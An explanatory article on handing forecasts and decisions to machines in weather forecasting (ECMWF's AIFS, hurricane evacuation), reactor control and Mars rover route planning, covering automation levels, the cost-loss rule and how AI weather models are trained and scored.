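# Delegating predictions and decisions to machines in weather forecasting, nuclear control and planetary missions

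## What is handed over in weather forecasting, nuclear control and planetary missions

On 25 February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 states, began issuing global forecasts from a neural network alongside those from its older model (ECMWF, 2025). Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reports a test in which software in Idaho sent instructions to a control rod in a small reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, while the reactor's own safety systems could still override it. In December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove twice on Mars along routes that an AI model had planned, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA.

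All of these are cases of delegation, which means letting a machine produce a prediction, choose an action or carry it out where a person did so before. The weather case fits that definition a little awkwardly, because computers have calculated forecasts for decades. The change in 2025 was that a neural network calculated forecasts using rules it had learned from past weather, whereas people wrote the equations in the older programs.

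The fields differ most in how much time a person has to intervene. A forecaster usually has hours between seeing a prediction and issuing a warning. A reactor operator may have only seconds, and nobody on Earth can steer a rover on another planet in real time.

### Four functions a machine can take over

"How automated is it?" is a poor question to ask of a whole system, since different parts of the job can sit in different hands. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They separated four:

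- gathering information, which means sensing and recording;
- analysing it, which means working out what state the world is in, or will soon be in;
- choosing an action from the available options;
- carrying that action out.

Each function has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic. In choosing an action, for example, a machine might list the options, recommend one, act once a person approves, act unless a person objects in time, or act and report afterwards.

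A person and a machine can also perform the same functions in parallel. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes this arrangement, in which one side's analysis is available to the other as extra information. The final action may follow the person's choice, the machine's, or some combination. A person can therefore formally make the whole decision but have little to go on except the machine's analysis.

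In United States hurricane forecasting, the level of automation varies widely between stages. Satellites and aircraft collect much of the data. An AI model from Google DeepMind can then generate 1,000 scenarios for a single storm, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), so the analysis is about as automated as it could be. Choosing a forecast is less automated. Specialists at the National Hurricane Center examine live aircraft and satellite data themselves, judge which models best capture the storm, and blend those. Some of the blending is automatic, and in 2026 the center added the DeepMind model to several of its "consensus aids", programs that combine the output of different models. People then interpret the results before deciding what to tell the public, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*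 (2026). People also carry out the entire response, such as an evacuation.

An emergency reactor shutdown involves little analysis, since the system only compares some measurements with fixed limits, but the decision to shut down and the shutdown itself are both fully automatic.

### From observations to a warning

A weather forecast passes through a chain of steps, and the neural network at ECMWF replaced one of them.

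ECMWF's forecasts start from around 60 million quality-controlled observations from satellites, planes, boats, buoys and ground stations. Local readings can help a great deal in predicting the next few hours, but Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues point out in *From space to forecast* that a forecast several days ahead needs data from the whole globe, including oceans, deserts and polar regions with few surface instruments. Satellites supply much of that data.

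Observations leave most of the atmosphere unmeasured. An operational model has about a billion variables but typically takes in about ten million observations, or roughly one for every hundred unknowns, according to the UK Met Office's *Data assimilation methods*. Weather services fill the gap with data assimilation, which ECMWF's *Fact sheet* defines as combining the latest observations with a short-range forecast to get the best possible estimate of the current state. Meteorologists call that estimate the analysis and the short-range forecast the background.

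A single temperature shows the principle. Suppose the background gives 10 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of 1 degree. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate starts from the background and moves part of the way towards the reading:

estimate = background + K × (reading − background), where K =² / [² + (reading error)²]

Here K is 4/5, so the estimate is 11.6 °C. The less reliable the background, the closer the estimate is to the reading. The real procedure estimates all the variables together. For its global forecast, the Met Office repeatedly adjusts the starting forecast until it fits the past six hours of observations closely enough, while keeping it consistent with the laws of physics.

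The analysis then goes into a model. A physics-based model steps equations of motion, heat and moisture forward in time, and ECMWF's version, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), does so on a grid with points 9 km apart. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere. ECMWF's is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Its input, as Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, sets out, is the state now and the state six hours ago, and its output is the state six hours from now:

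state(t + 6 h) = f[state(t), state(t − 6 h)]

The program feeds each output back in as the next input. Sixty such steps make a 15-day forecast, which ECMWF produces four times a day.

Developers train the function f on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. They most often use ERA5, which holds hourly estimates from 1940 to the present on a grid of about a quarter of a degree. ECMWF trained the first operational AIFS on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022, then tuned it on data from its own operational system.

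The physics-based model is therefore still part of forecasting. It helped produce the training data, and it still helps produce the starting point of every forecast, since both systems need data assimilation to begin, as Dance (2025) notes. ECMWF researchers are also working on networks that forecast directly from observations, which would remove the assimilation step as well.

A single forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is. Weather services therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same period whose spread indicates the uncertainty. The AI ensemble that ECMWF (2025) put into operation in July 2025 consists of 51 slightly different forecasts. If 17 of them predict a gale at a port, a first estimate of the chance of a gale there is one in three. The spread generally widens with lead time, the time between issuing a forecast and the event it predicts.

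In weather forecasting, people interpret the models' output. NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, describes its AI models' output as guidance for forecasters. In Britain, physics-based models still underpin the national warning service, and meteorologists resolve disagreements between models and issue the advice, according to the Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting*. The colour of a British warning depends on a grid of impact against likelihood. The Met Office explains that yellow can mean either minor disruption or severe disruption in which forecasters have less confidence. The judgement about impact concerns roads, rivers and people rather than the state of the atmosphere.

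### Control and protection in a reactor

In a fission reactor, uranium nuclei split and release neutrons, which split more nuclei. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them in slows the reaction and pulling them out lets it speed up.

Two sets of equipment act on this process. The control system keeps the plant at its desired operating point by repeatedly comparing the measured power with the target and adjusting rods or coolant flow to close the gap. The protection system is separate equipment whose only task is to bring the plant to a safe state. If power, temperature or pressure passes a fixed limit, it inserts the rods to shut the reactor down. Designers commonly give it several measuring channels and combine their signals by voting, so that one broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor block one. In many designs, electromagnets hold the shutdown rods above the core and gravity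 drops them in when the current stops, so a power cut also shuts the reactor down.

A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without harm. For a reactor, that means being shut down and cooled. Cooling matters as much as inserting the control rods, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction ends, at first at several per cent of full power.

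Engineers keep a reactor's control and safety systems separate so that a fault in the complicated control system does not disable the simpler safety system. This separation also makes the control system a natural place for delegation. In the Purdue test, the learned software worked on the control side and did not replace the safety systems. The team had used reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and reward, usually in simulation. It also used a digital twin, a simulation of one particular machine that receives data from that machine.

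Automation in nuclear plants is much older than any of this, and part of the motive was human error, which the foreword to the IAEA's *The Role of Automation and Humans in Nuclear Power Plants* (1992) counts among the principal factors in possible accidents. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency.)

Two other nuclear settings divide the work differently. A fusion experiment heats hydrogen into a plasma, an electrically charged gas, and many designs use magnetic fields to hold it off the walls. The plasma can shift within thousandths of a second, too fast for a person to correct, so the choice is between kinds of automatic controller. In nuclear warning, satellites, radars and computers gather and analyse signs of an attack, but states have kept the decision to launch with people. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile in flight, so there is no safe state to return to after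 a mistaken launch.

### Commanding a spacecraft across a light delay

Mars is on average about 225 million km from Earth, and a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to travel that far. An operator who saw a hazard and sent a "stop" command would be reacting to a picture 12.5 minutes old, and the command would take another 12.5 minutes to arrive. The one-way delay to Mars varies from about 3 to about 22 minutes as the planets move, and the delay to Saturn is always more than an hour.

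Mission teams therefore write commands in batches. On a typical day for a Mars rover, the team sends a sequence of instructions in the Martian morning. The rover carries it out with no one watching, and orbiters relay the results later in the day. People on Earth then study the results and write the next sequence. For 28 years, human planners have planned drives by examining the terrain and sketching routes as waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. According to JPL, they usually place these no more than 100 m apart and send the plan through NASA's Deep Space Network of radio antennas.

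The rover was thus carrying out drives itself, and making some of the small choices on the way between waypoints, long before the AI-planned drives. In the December 2025 drives, AI also placed the waypoints, a job that people on Earth had done with time to check it.

When something goes wrong on board, a spacecraft's main defence is safe mode. Its software stops all non-essential activity, keeps power and temperature within limits, tries to keep a radio link open and waits for instructions. This gives the team days to respond if they need them, but science observations are lost in the meantime. Safe mode only works when waiting is harmless. A lander descending through the Martian atmosphere reaches the ground in about seven minutes, and would crash if it stopped to wait for instructions.

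Weather services have no safe mode either. Storms arrive whether or not the model is working, so a service that switches off a bad model needs a forecast from another source.

### What someone approving a hand-over has to settle

Each of these cases raises the questions of what to delegate, what understanding is lost by delegating it, and how to ensure reliability and oversight.

Deciding what to delegate requires a fair comparison between the machine and whatever did the job before. For forecasts, that means using a proper score, which a forecaster optimises, on average, by stating the probabilities he or she believes. A simple example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain and says so expects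 a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming certainty of rain would give an expected score of 0.30, which is worse. Good average scores may still be weak evidence of skill at forecasting out-of-record events, which are more extreme than anything in the historical data for the place concerned.

Forecasters already notice the loss of understanding. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that not knowing why an AI model is right makes him and his colleagues "a little uncomfortable". Whether the loss is dangerous in practice depends on what people used the understanding for, such as spotting an impossible forecast.

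Most of the terms used to describe reliability come from engineering. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails when it is needed. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand demands and are independent, they will fail together once in a million. A common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition disables several supposedly independent safeguards, can make the real probability much higher. Designers also set an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which a machine has been shown to work and is allowed to act. They can add a run-time monitor, a simple checker that switches to a fallback when the machine passes a limit during use. The fallback may be an older program, a safe state or a person. If it is a person, the reliability calculation must also include automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

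## Choosing which decisions a machine may take

Someone who has to approve a hand-over can learn a lot from six questions about the decision itself, before looking at any particular machine:

1. How much time is there to decide?
2. Can anyone reverse a wrong decision?
3. Is there a safe state to fall back on?
4. How often do outcomes come back to correct the machine?
5. Is it cheaper to check an answer than to produce one?
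6. Will future cases resemble past ones?

Other writers have proposed similar lists. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes uncertainty, verifiability and reversibility among the task features that should shape how people delegate to AI agents. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, bases a machine's freedom on how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the output, how much harm an error would do and how well the machine has done on that type of task. Neither list includes a safe state, which matters a great deal for reactors and spacecraft.

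### Why each question matters

A person can make a decision only if there is enough time to notice the problem, understand it and act. If a person needs 30 seconds and a response is needed within 5, requiring human approval prevents any response in time. The choice is then between letting a machine decide and redesigning the plant to allow more time. When there are hours to spare, keeping a person involved has few drawbacks. *What Is Six Hours Worth* (Regnier, 2020) reports that evacuation decisions typically need 48 to 72 hours' lead time, which is long enough for officials to meet and discuss the decision.

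An error generally does less harm if it can be reversed. A controller that moves a control rod too far can move it back. The Spirit rover, however, drove into a sand trap on Mars in 2009 and never got out. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as executing a financial trade, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. The irreversible step often comes late in a task, so it makes sense to put a check just before it. A rover team, for example, can easily discard a bad route before it transmits the commands.

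A safe state is a harmless condition that a machine can fall back to when its information is poor. A rover can usually stop where it is, and a reactor can shut down. US federal regulations (eCFR) cover the parts that keep a reactor in a "safe shutdown condition" as well as those that get it there. Evacuation moves people away from danger but has its own risks, so it isn't a safe state in this sense. Domestic Preparedness notes that people died during the evacuation of Houston before Hurricane Rita in 2005.

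Feedback is plentiful for predictions and much scarcer for decisions. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) issued 240 forecasts for Atlantic storms in 2025 and then compared them with the storms' actual positions, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). An evacuation order can't be checked this way, because if people leave and the sea floods their street, nobody observes how many would have died at home. Rare events may also never provide enough trials to establish reliability. *HAIF* has a sensible rule that a machine is given more autonomy only on evidence from the same type of task at a lower level of autonomy. A system that has never done the task starts as "unproven", however capable it is in general.

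Checking is most useful when it takes less work than doing the job again. Before Perseverance's AI-planned drives, JPL ran the commands through a digital twin of the rover and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables. Engineers also reviewed the route and made only minor changes, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. One change relied on ground-level photographs that the AI had not seen, which showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect the method to halve planning time, but the company is describing its own product, and the saving would shrink if reviewers had to redraw the routes. A five-day hurricane forecast cannot be checked so easily, because on the day it is issued forecasters can only compare it with other forecasts.

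Finally, a good record is evidence about future cases only if they resemble past ones. Ordinary daily temperatures mostly do, but rapid intensification, in which a hurricane strengthens very quickly, is harder to predict. In the eastern North Pacific in 2025, the NHC's official forecasts had a higher detection rate for these episodes than the models its forecasters used. Engineers and planners can also make future cases differ from past ones by loading a new type of fuel into a reactor or building houses on a coast that used to be empty.

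The time available determines whether a person can take part at all. Reversibility and safe states limit the damage from an error, while the other three answers determine how well anybody can know the error rate. Because the answers matter in different ways, scoring each one and adding up the scores would be a mistake. A decision is least suitable for delegation when an error would cause severe, permanent damage and the error rate is unknown. *HAIF* restricts the use of AI where an error would have serious consequences and either the output is hard to verify or the machine's ability is unproven.

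### Separating the prediction from the decision

Most of these decisions involve a prediction, and an organisation that means to delegate only the prediction can accidentally delegate the decision too. The cost-loss rule keeps the two separate. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) explains the rule for users of weather forecasts.

Suppose that acting costs C whether or not the event happens, and that if the event does happen, acting avoids a loss L. Let p be the probability of the event. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of p × L, so acting is worthwhile when

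p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

The forecast supplies p but not C or L, which depend on who is deciding and what they care about. In a study that ECMWF described, most participants would plan a beach trip once the chance of good weather exceeded about 70%, but a lower chance of dangerous wind was generally enough for them to avoid it on a camping trip.

In an example with invented numbers, a county estimates that an evacuation would cost $50 million, including lost work, travel and road accidents. It estimates the avoidable loss, L, at $500 million, mostly from deaths and injuries. Flood damage to houses doesn't count towards L because evacuating people doesn't prevent it. The threshold is therefore 50/500, or 10%.

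An older model gives an 8% chance of a dangerous storm surge, the rise in sea level that a storm drives ashore. Evacuating would cost $50 million and avoid an expected loss of $40 million, so the county waits. A better model gives a 14% chance, which raises the expected loss to $70 million, so the county should order an evacuation.

But suppose that three officials all accept the 14% and disagree about the other numbers:

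| Official's view (invented numbers) | C | L | Threshold C/L | Order at 14%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the county's figures | $50 million | $500 million | 10% | Yes |
| Thinks a needless evacuation makes people ignore the next order | $100 million | $500 million | 20% | No |
| Thinks the county undervalues the lives at risk | $50 million | $1,000 million | 5% | Yes, and at 8% too |

The three officials agree about the storm, so a better estimate of its probability can't settle which of them is right about C and L. It can make their disagreement matter less, because with a perfect forecast p would always be 0 or 1, and all three would act alike.

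Hurricane forecasts are not close to that at the lead times evacuations need. In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, Regnier (2008) used a model of storm motion based on historical tracks to calculate what happens if officials accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes. At least 76% of their evacuations would be false alarms, and in some places over 90%. The share is probably lower now, because the NHC's track errors at one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades, but someone still has to choose between more false alarms and more missed storms.

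Surprisingly little is known about the real values of C and L. In *The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations*, Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues (2024) used mobile phone movement data to estimate that evacuations cost between $11 million and more than $120 million per storm, excluding expenses such as lodging. They found few earlier estimates. On average, the evacuations cost about a tenth as much as the value economists put on the lives lost. Those deaths happened despite the evacuations, so this ratio is not C/L. L is the value of the lives that evacuation saved, which nobody has measured.

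The rule also affects how an organisation should test a machine. Palmer and Richardson compared ECMWF's ensemble with its single high-resolution forecast for summer rain over Europe in 2014. For users with a very low or very high C/L, the single forecast was no more useful than knowing how often such rain usually falls. The ensemble was useful to a much wider range of users. The Brier score, once rescaled against that long-run frequency, equals the average of a forecast's value to users over every C/L from 0 to 1. A model can therefore have a better score than another and still be no more useful to a county that acts at a 10% probability. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing physics-based and machine-learning models on decision tasks in agriculture, civil protection and renewable energy.

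### Eight decisions compared

The table below applies the six questions to eight decisions. The last column gives the division of work that the answers seem to favour.

| Decision | Time to decide | Reversible? | Safe state? | Do outcomes come back? | Cheaper to check than produce? | Future like the past? | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily temperature forecast | Hours | Yes, by issuing an update | None, but another model can stand in | Every day | Not in advance | Mostly, except for records | Machine predicts |
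| Hurricane evacuation order | Hours to days | Only in part | No; leaving and staying both carry risk | Rarely, and only for the option chosen | No | Partly | Machine predicts, official decides |
| Fine power adjustment in a reactor | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Yes, shutdown | Continuously | Yes, against simple limits | Yes, within the operating envelope | Machine acts within limits |
| Emergency shutdown | Seconds or less | Yes, by restarting | Yes, if cooling works | Rarely in earnest, often in tests | Yes, against fixed limits | Known physics covers most cases | Machine acts on a fixed rule |
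| Rover's path | Hours before the drive | Until the rover gets stuck | Usually, by stopping | After every drive | Yes, in simulation | Mostly, until the terrain changes | Machine plans, people check |
| Landing abort | Seconds | Rarely | Only if the craft can climb away | Very rarely | Only against preset limits | Poorly | Machine acts on rules set in advance |
| Choice of science target | Usually hours or days | Until the rover leaves or uses up a sample tube | Yes, by waiting | Slowly, and scientists may disagree | Partly, from a shortlist | Least for the most interesting finds | Machine suggests, scientists choose |
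| Nuclear launch | Minutes | No | Waiting, but only if the alarm is false | No usable record | No | Unknown | People decide |

Some rows would change with the design of the system. A lander with enough fuel to return to orbit can abort during part of its descent, but one hanging from a parachute above Mars cannot. Selecting science targets involves two jobs, finding candidates and choosing among them. Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, expects AI tools to search huge numbers of rover images and flag interesting features for the science team. Missing a rock does little harm if scientists can still look for themselves, but the harm grows if they stop looking.

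### Why shutdown became automatic and evacuation did not

The Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which entered the US licensing rules in 1971, called for a protection system that acts automatically to keep the fuel within its limits. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Review Plan* assigns this function to the reactor trip system, which shuts down the reactor by inserting the control rods.

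Speed is the obvious reason to let a machine shut down a reactor, but the cost-loss rule gives another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unnecessary shutdown costs $2 million in lost electricity and a necessary one avoids $2 billion of damage. Shutdown is then worthwhile when the probability of that damage exceeds 0.1%. If the damage estimate is five times too high, the threshold rises to 0.5%, but in practice the policy is still to shut down at any serious sign of trouble. Engineers can therefore set the limits in advance without agreeing on the exact value of L. For an evacuation, the threshold may be nearer 10%, and forecasts a few days ahead often give probabilities close to that, so the decision depends on the disputed numbers.

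The two decisions also differ in that a shutdown is based on present measurements, while an evacuation is based on a forecast for two or three days ahead. A plant's owner, who accepted the rules as a condition of running the plant, bears most of the immediate cost of an unnecessary shutdown. Households pay for an unnecessary evacuation, and most of them had no part in setting the threshold.

A machine could not complete an evacuation just by issuing the order. Florida's counties can order people to leave but can't force them to go, according to the local television station WPTV. Gellman and colleagues found that communities responded strongly to mandatory orders but showed no measurable response to voluntary ones. The outcome depends on how residents respond to the order, unlike a reactor shutdown, in which control rods drop into the core.

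### Accuracy and answerability

Some people would delegate any decision where machines have a better measured record than people. Others think some decisions need a person who must answer for them, even if that person is somewhat less accurate.

The best argument for assigning decisions by accuracy is that an official's ability to explain a fatal mistake is little comfort to those who suffer from it if a machine would have avoided the mistake. If having to answer for decisions makes officials more careful, their record should already reflect that. Accountability can also make decisions worse, for instance if an official fears blame for a needless evacuation more than the small chance of a disaster.

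Hurricane Ian in 2022 partly supports this argument. Under the 2018 emergency plan of Lee County, Florida, even a 10% chance of a six-foot surge was enough to evacuate Zone A, which includes the barrier islands and shoreline, according to GBH (2022). Three days before landfall, the NHC predicted a surge of 4 to 7 feet along the county's coast. Neighbouring Charlotte County ordered people out the next day, but Lee County waited another day. Medical examiners counted 144 deaths from the storm, 72 of them in Lee County, according to WINK News (2023). A program applying the plan's threshold would probably have ordered the evacuation earlier. How many lives that would have saved is unknown, since some residents would have stayed anyway.

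The county had adopted its "just-in-time" policy in response to past over-evacuation, and it blamed the late order on an unforeseen shift in the surge forecasts, according to WGCU News (2022). Even under that policy, the plan called for moving the most vulnerable coastal residents 48 hours before landfall. Lee County's *Hurricane Ian After-Action Report* credits its leaders with using existing plans to guide their decisions amid an uncertain forecast, which is hard to reconcile with either deadline. John Renne, an urban planning expert at Florida Atlantic University, told The Christian Science Monitor's *Evacuation orders, safety, and Florida's hurricane culture* that the call seemed reasonable. He said that if Ian had continued towards Tampa, extra cars from evacuations elsewhere could have clogged the highways. A rule based only on the local surge would not account for that traffic.

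The best argument for an answerable person is that measured accuracy covers only p. Setting C and L means deciding whose losses count and by how much, and no later observation will show that an official gave the wrong weight to a week's wages or an elderly resident's life. People who object need someone who will give reasons, and whom they can remove from office if the reasons are bad. Tomašev and colleagues treat the assignment of responsibility and authority as part of delegation itself. (Legal responsibility is a separate matter.)

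The two positions recommend much the same thing on most rows of the table. Elected officials don't need to approve a forecast of tomorrow's temperature or a small control rod movement. For an emergency shutdown or a landing abort, people can answer for the limits they set beforehand, and requiring someone to approve the action at the time would only add delay. "Accuracy" has no settled meaning in choosing a science target, because the choice depends partly on what scientists want to know. Even someone who cares only about measured accuracy has no grounds for delegating a nuclear launch, because there is no record of correct and incorrect launches to test a machine against, and warning systems have produced false alarms.

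Evacuation is the row where they conflict. A supporter of delegation can propose that elected officials set C and L in public before the season starts, and that a program then issue the order whenever p passes the threshold. This is a good proposal, and it resembles what engineers do for reactor shutdown, but officials can't list in advance everything that might matter, as the Tampa traffic shows. A reasonable compromise would have the program raise the alarm at the agreed threshold and give a named official a fixed time to issue the order or publish a reason for refusing. That keeps someone answerable and makes it harder to let the deadline pass without a decision.

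It also helps to identify which argument someone is making for keeping people involved. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett gives a "resounding 'no'" when asked whether AI will replace hurricane forecasters. He argues mainly that experts who understand the tools' strengths and weaknesses produce better forecasts and warnings, and he describes the official forecast as more skilful than any individual model. That is largely a claim about accuracy, and recent results have begun to challenge it. Cangialosi and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead in 2025. In 2026, up to 6 September, the model also roughly matched the official forecasts of storm intensity, although one of the consensus aids did better still, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane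 model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). If the models become more accurate relative to the official forecasts, the case for having people adjust the forecast will weaken, but the case for having an official decide on the evacuation won't weaken in the same way, because it depends on who should set C and L.

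## Testing a weather model against ordinary weather

Weather forecasts are easy to test because testers can compare them with the actual weather every day, but the result depends on which days, places and quantities they pick and on what they count as an error. Some of an AI weather model's faults come directly from how its developers train it, so it helps to know first how the model works.

### How AIFS makes a forecast

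AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, stores the state of the atmosphere as a list of numbers for each point on a global grid of more than 500,000 points, about 31 km apart. The list covers wind, temperature, humidity and the height of the pressure surfaces at 13 levels, along with surface quantities such as soil moisture. The model takes the current state and the one from six hours earlier as inputs, which together show how the weather is changing.

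Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, document the version that ECMWF released in August 2025 to correct a rainfall fault in the first one. ("Single" means that it makes one forecast rather than an ensemble.) Each six-hour step has three stages:

1. An encoder condenses the two input states onto a coarser grid of 40,320 points, about one degree apart.
2. A processor with 16 layers combines information from neighbouring points and works out the condensed state six hours later.
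3. A decoder turns that back into winds, temperatures and so on at the original grid points.

The new state, except for rain and cloud, then becomes an input to the next step. The decoder produces new values for rain and cloud at every step.

ECMWF set the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, by training it in two phases. In the first, the network made single six-hour predictions from ERA5 data. After each batch of 16 examples, the training program compared the predictions with the reanalysis and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the error. It made 260,000 of these adjustments.

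The first phase did not train the network on its own imperfect outputs, which become its inputs after the first step of a real forecast. In the second phase, ECMWF therefore had the network forecast from its own predictions, starting with one step and working up to 12 steps, or 72 hours. This phase used ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022, which are closer than ERA5 to the data that live forecasts start from.

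Training takes about three days on a supercomputer. After that, a ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor. Kocsis and Baran (2026) report in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* that AIFS is ten times faster than the physics-based model and uses about a thousandth of the energy. The speed also helps with testing, because one processor could run two forecasts for every day of a past year in about 30 hours.

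### Why squared error makes forecasts smooth

Training needs a loss function, a formula that turns each forecast's errors into a single number to reduce. AIFS Single uses the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between forecast and truth at each point, with more weight on some variables and on levels nearer the ground.

Squaring has a side effect. If x is the forecast and Y is the uncertain outcome, then

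expected squared error = (x − average of Y)² + variance of Y

The variance doesn't depend on x, so the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, even when that average could never happen. Suppose a band of rain has an even chance of hitting a town with 40 mm or missing it. The network learns to predict 20 mm, because that forecast has an expected squared error of 400, while a forecast of either 0 or 40 mm would have 800.

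On a map, this means spreading moderate rain across every place the band might go. A sharp band in the wrong place would count as two errors, one where the rain fell and one where the forecast put it. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

AIFS shows this effect. Real skies are mostly clear or overcast, but Moldovan and colleagues found that the model predicted these conditions too rarely and partial cloud too often. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* lists overly smooth forecasts, with too little variation at scales below 1,000 km, as a result of squared-error training. The second phase of training may add to the problem, because training on longer forecasts is known to damp small-scale detail.

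Developers can avoid this by training an ensemble and scoring all its members together. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or lower, and y is the value that occurred. The term 1{z ≥ y} equals 1 if z is at least y and 0 if it isn't. For any one threshold z, the squared bracket is the Brier score for the question "will the value be z or lower?", so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. It is a proper score, and lower is better. For an ensemble, the same quantity can take a more convenient form:

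CRPS = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

where x and x′ are ensemble members picked at random. The first term penalises members for being far from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. In the example of the town, three possible ensembles would score as follows.

| Ensemble | Expected squared error of its average | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Every member predicts 20 mm | 400 | 20 mm |
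| Every member predicts 40 mm | 800 | 20 mm |
| Half predict 0 mm and half predict 40 mm | 400 | 10 mm |

Squared error doesn't distinguish the first ensemble from the third. The third, in which every member is something that could happen, has a clearly better CRPS.

The network must also be able to produce different forecasts from the same starting point. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, takes in 32 random numbers along with the weather data, and different numbers lead to different forecasts, according to the supplement to Alet, Andersson and colleagues' *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*.

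A good CRPS at each point doesn't guarantee realistic patterns across a map. In May 2026, ECMWF replaced the CRPS-based loss in its AI ensemble with one that works at several spatial scales. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that this and other changes reduced artefacts in the forecasts.

### Scoring AIFS on a year it had not seen

A sound test uses weather from after the training period. Moldovan and colleagues trained AIFS on data up to 2022 and scored it on forecasts started at midnight and noon (UTC) on every day of 2023. Holding back random days from the training years would be a weaker test, because weather changes little from one day to the next and the network would have trained on days much like the test days. Even a later year becomes a weaker test as developers reuse it. If they score ten versions on 2023 and keep the best, some of that version's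 lead will be due to chance.

AIFS was compared with IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, at the same lead times. One measure was anomaly correlation, which shows how well predicted departures from normal weather match the real ones. By this measure, AIFS was 12 to 24 hours better in the Northern Hemisphere between three and ten days ahead, so a five-day AIFS forecast was about as good as an IFS forecast for four to four and a half days ahead.

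Rain was more mixed. Against measurements from weather stations, AIFS gained about a day over the IFS on an overall rainfall score. It did best with daily totals between 1 and 10 mm. Above 10 mm, it predicted rain too rarely, as the frequency bias shows:

frequency bias = number of times the model predicted the event / number of times the event happened

A model that predicted such rain 80 times when it fell 100 times would have a bias of 0.8. AIFS's bias was well below 1. Above 10 mm, it also did worse than the IFS on a second measure, the share of wet days it correctly predicted minus the share of other days on which it gave a false alarm. Moldovan and colleagues think smoothing and the coarser grid are the likely causes.

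Ten millimetres in a day is ordinary rain in much of Europe, so this weakness affects forecasts of everyday weather as well as disasters. A farmer deciding whether to spray crops might do well to switch to AIFS, while a city worried about overflowing drains would have good reason to keep the IFS. If both relied on the overall rainfall score, they would choose the same model.

More and newer training data seem to explain most of the new AIFS version's improvement over the previous one in large-scale weather scores. When the team retrained the new version on less data, with nothing later than 2020, it scored about the same as the old one on large-scale weather, though the comparison isn't perfect because the two training procedures differed. A service that adopts an AI model should therefore expect to retrain it regularly and test it again each time.

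### Checking against weather stations

Most of the scores for 2023 used the IFS analysis as the true weather. Both models start from that analysis, which comes partly from a physics-based model, so an error in the analysis could go unnoticed. Station measurements are a more independent check, but stations are unevenly distributed and measure the weather at a point rather than across a grid square.

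Kocsis and Baran, at the University of Debrecen, compared wind speed forecasts from ECMWF's AI ensemble and its physics-based one at 9,246 stations. The forecasts were for 10 m above the ground, from 13 September to 30 November 2025. The physics-based ensemble was better at every lead time from one to 15 days, and the AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4% worse. The physics-based ensemble's finer grid may be part of the reason.

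They then applied post-processing, a statistical correction based on the previous 60 days of forecasts and measurements, which removed most of the gap between the ensembles. With the better of two correction methods, the physics-based ensemble kept a significant lead for the first four days, and the two did not differ significantly from day five to day 12. Before correction, both ensembles had scored worse than simply using the station's 50 most recent wind readings as the forecast.

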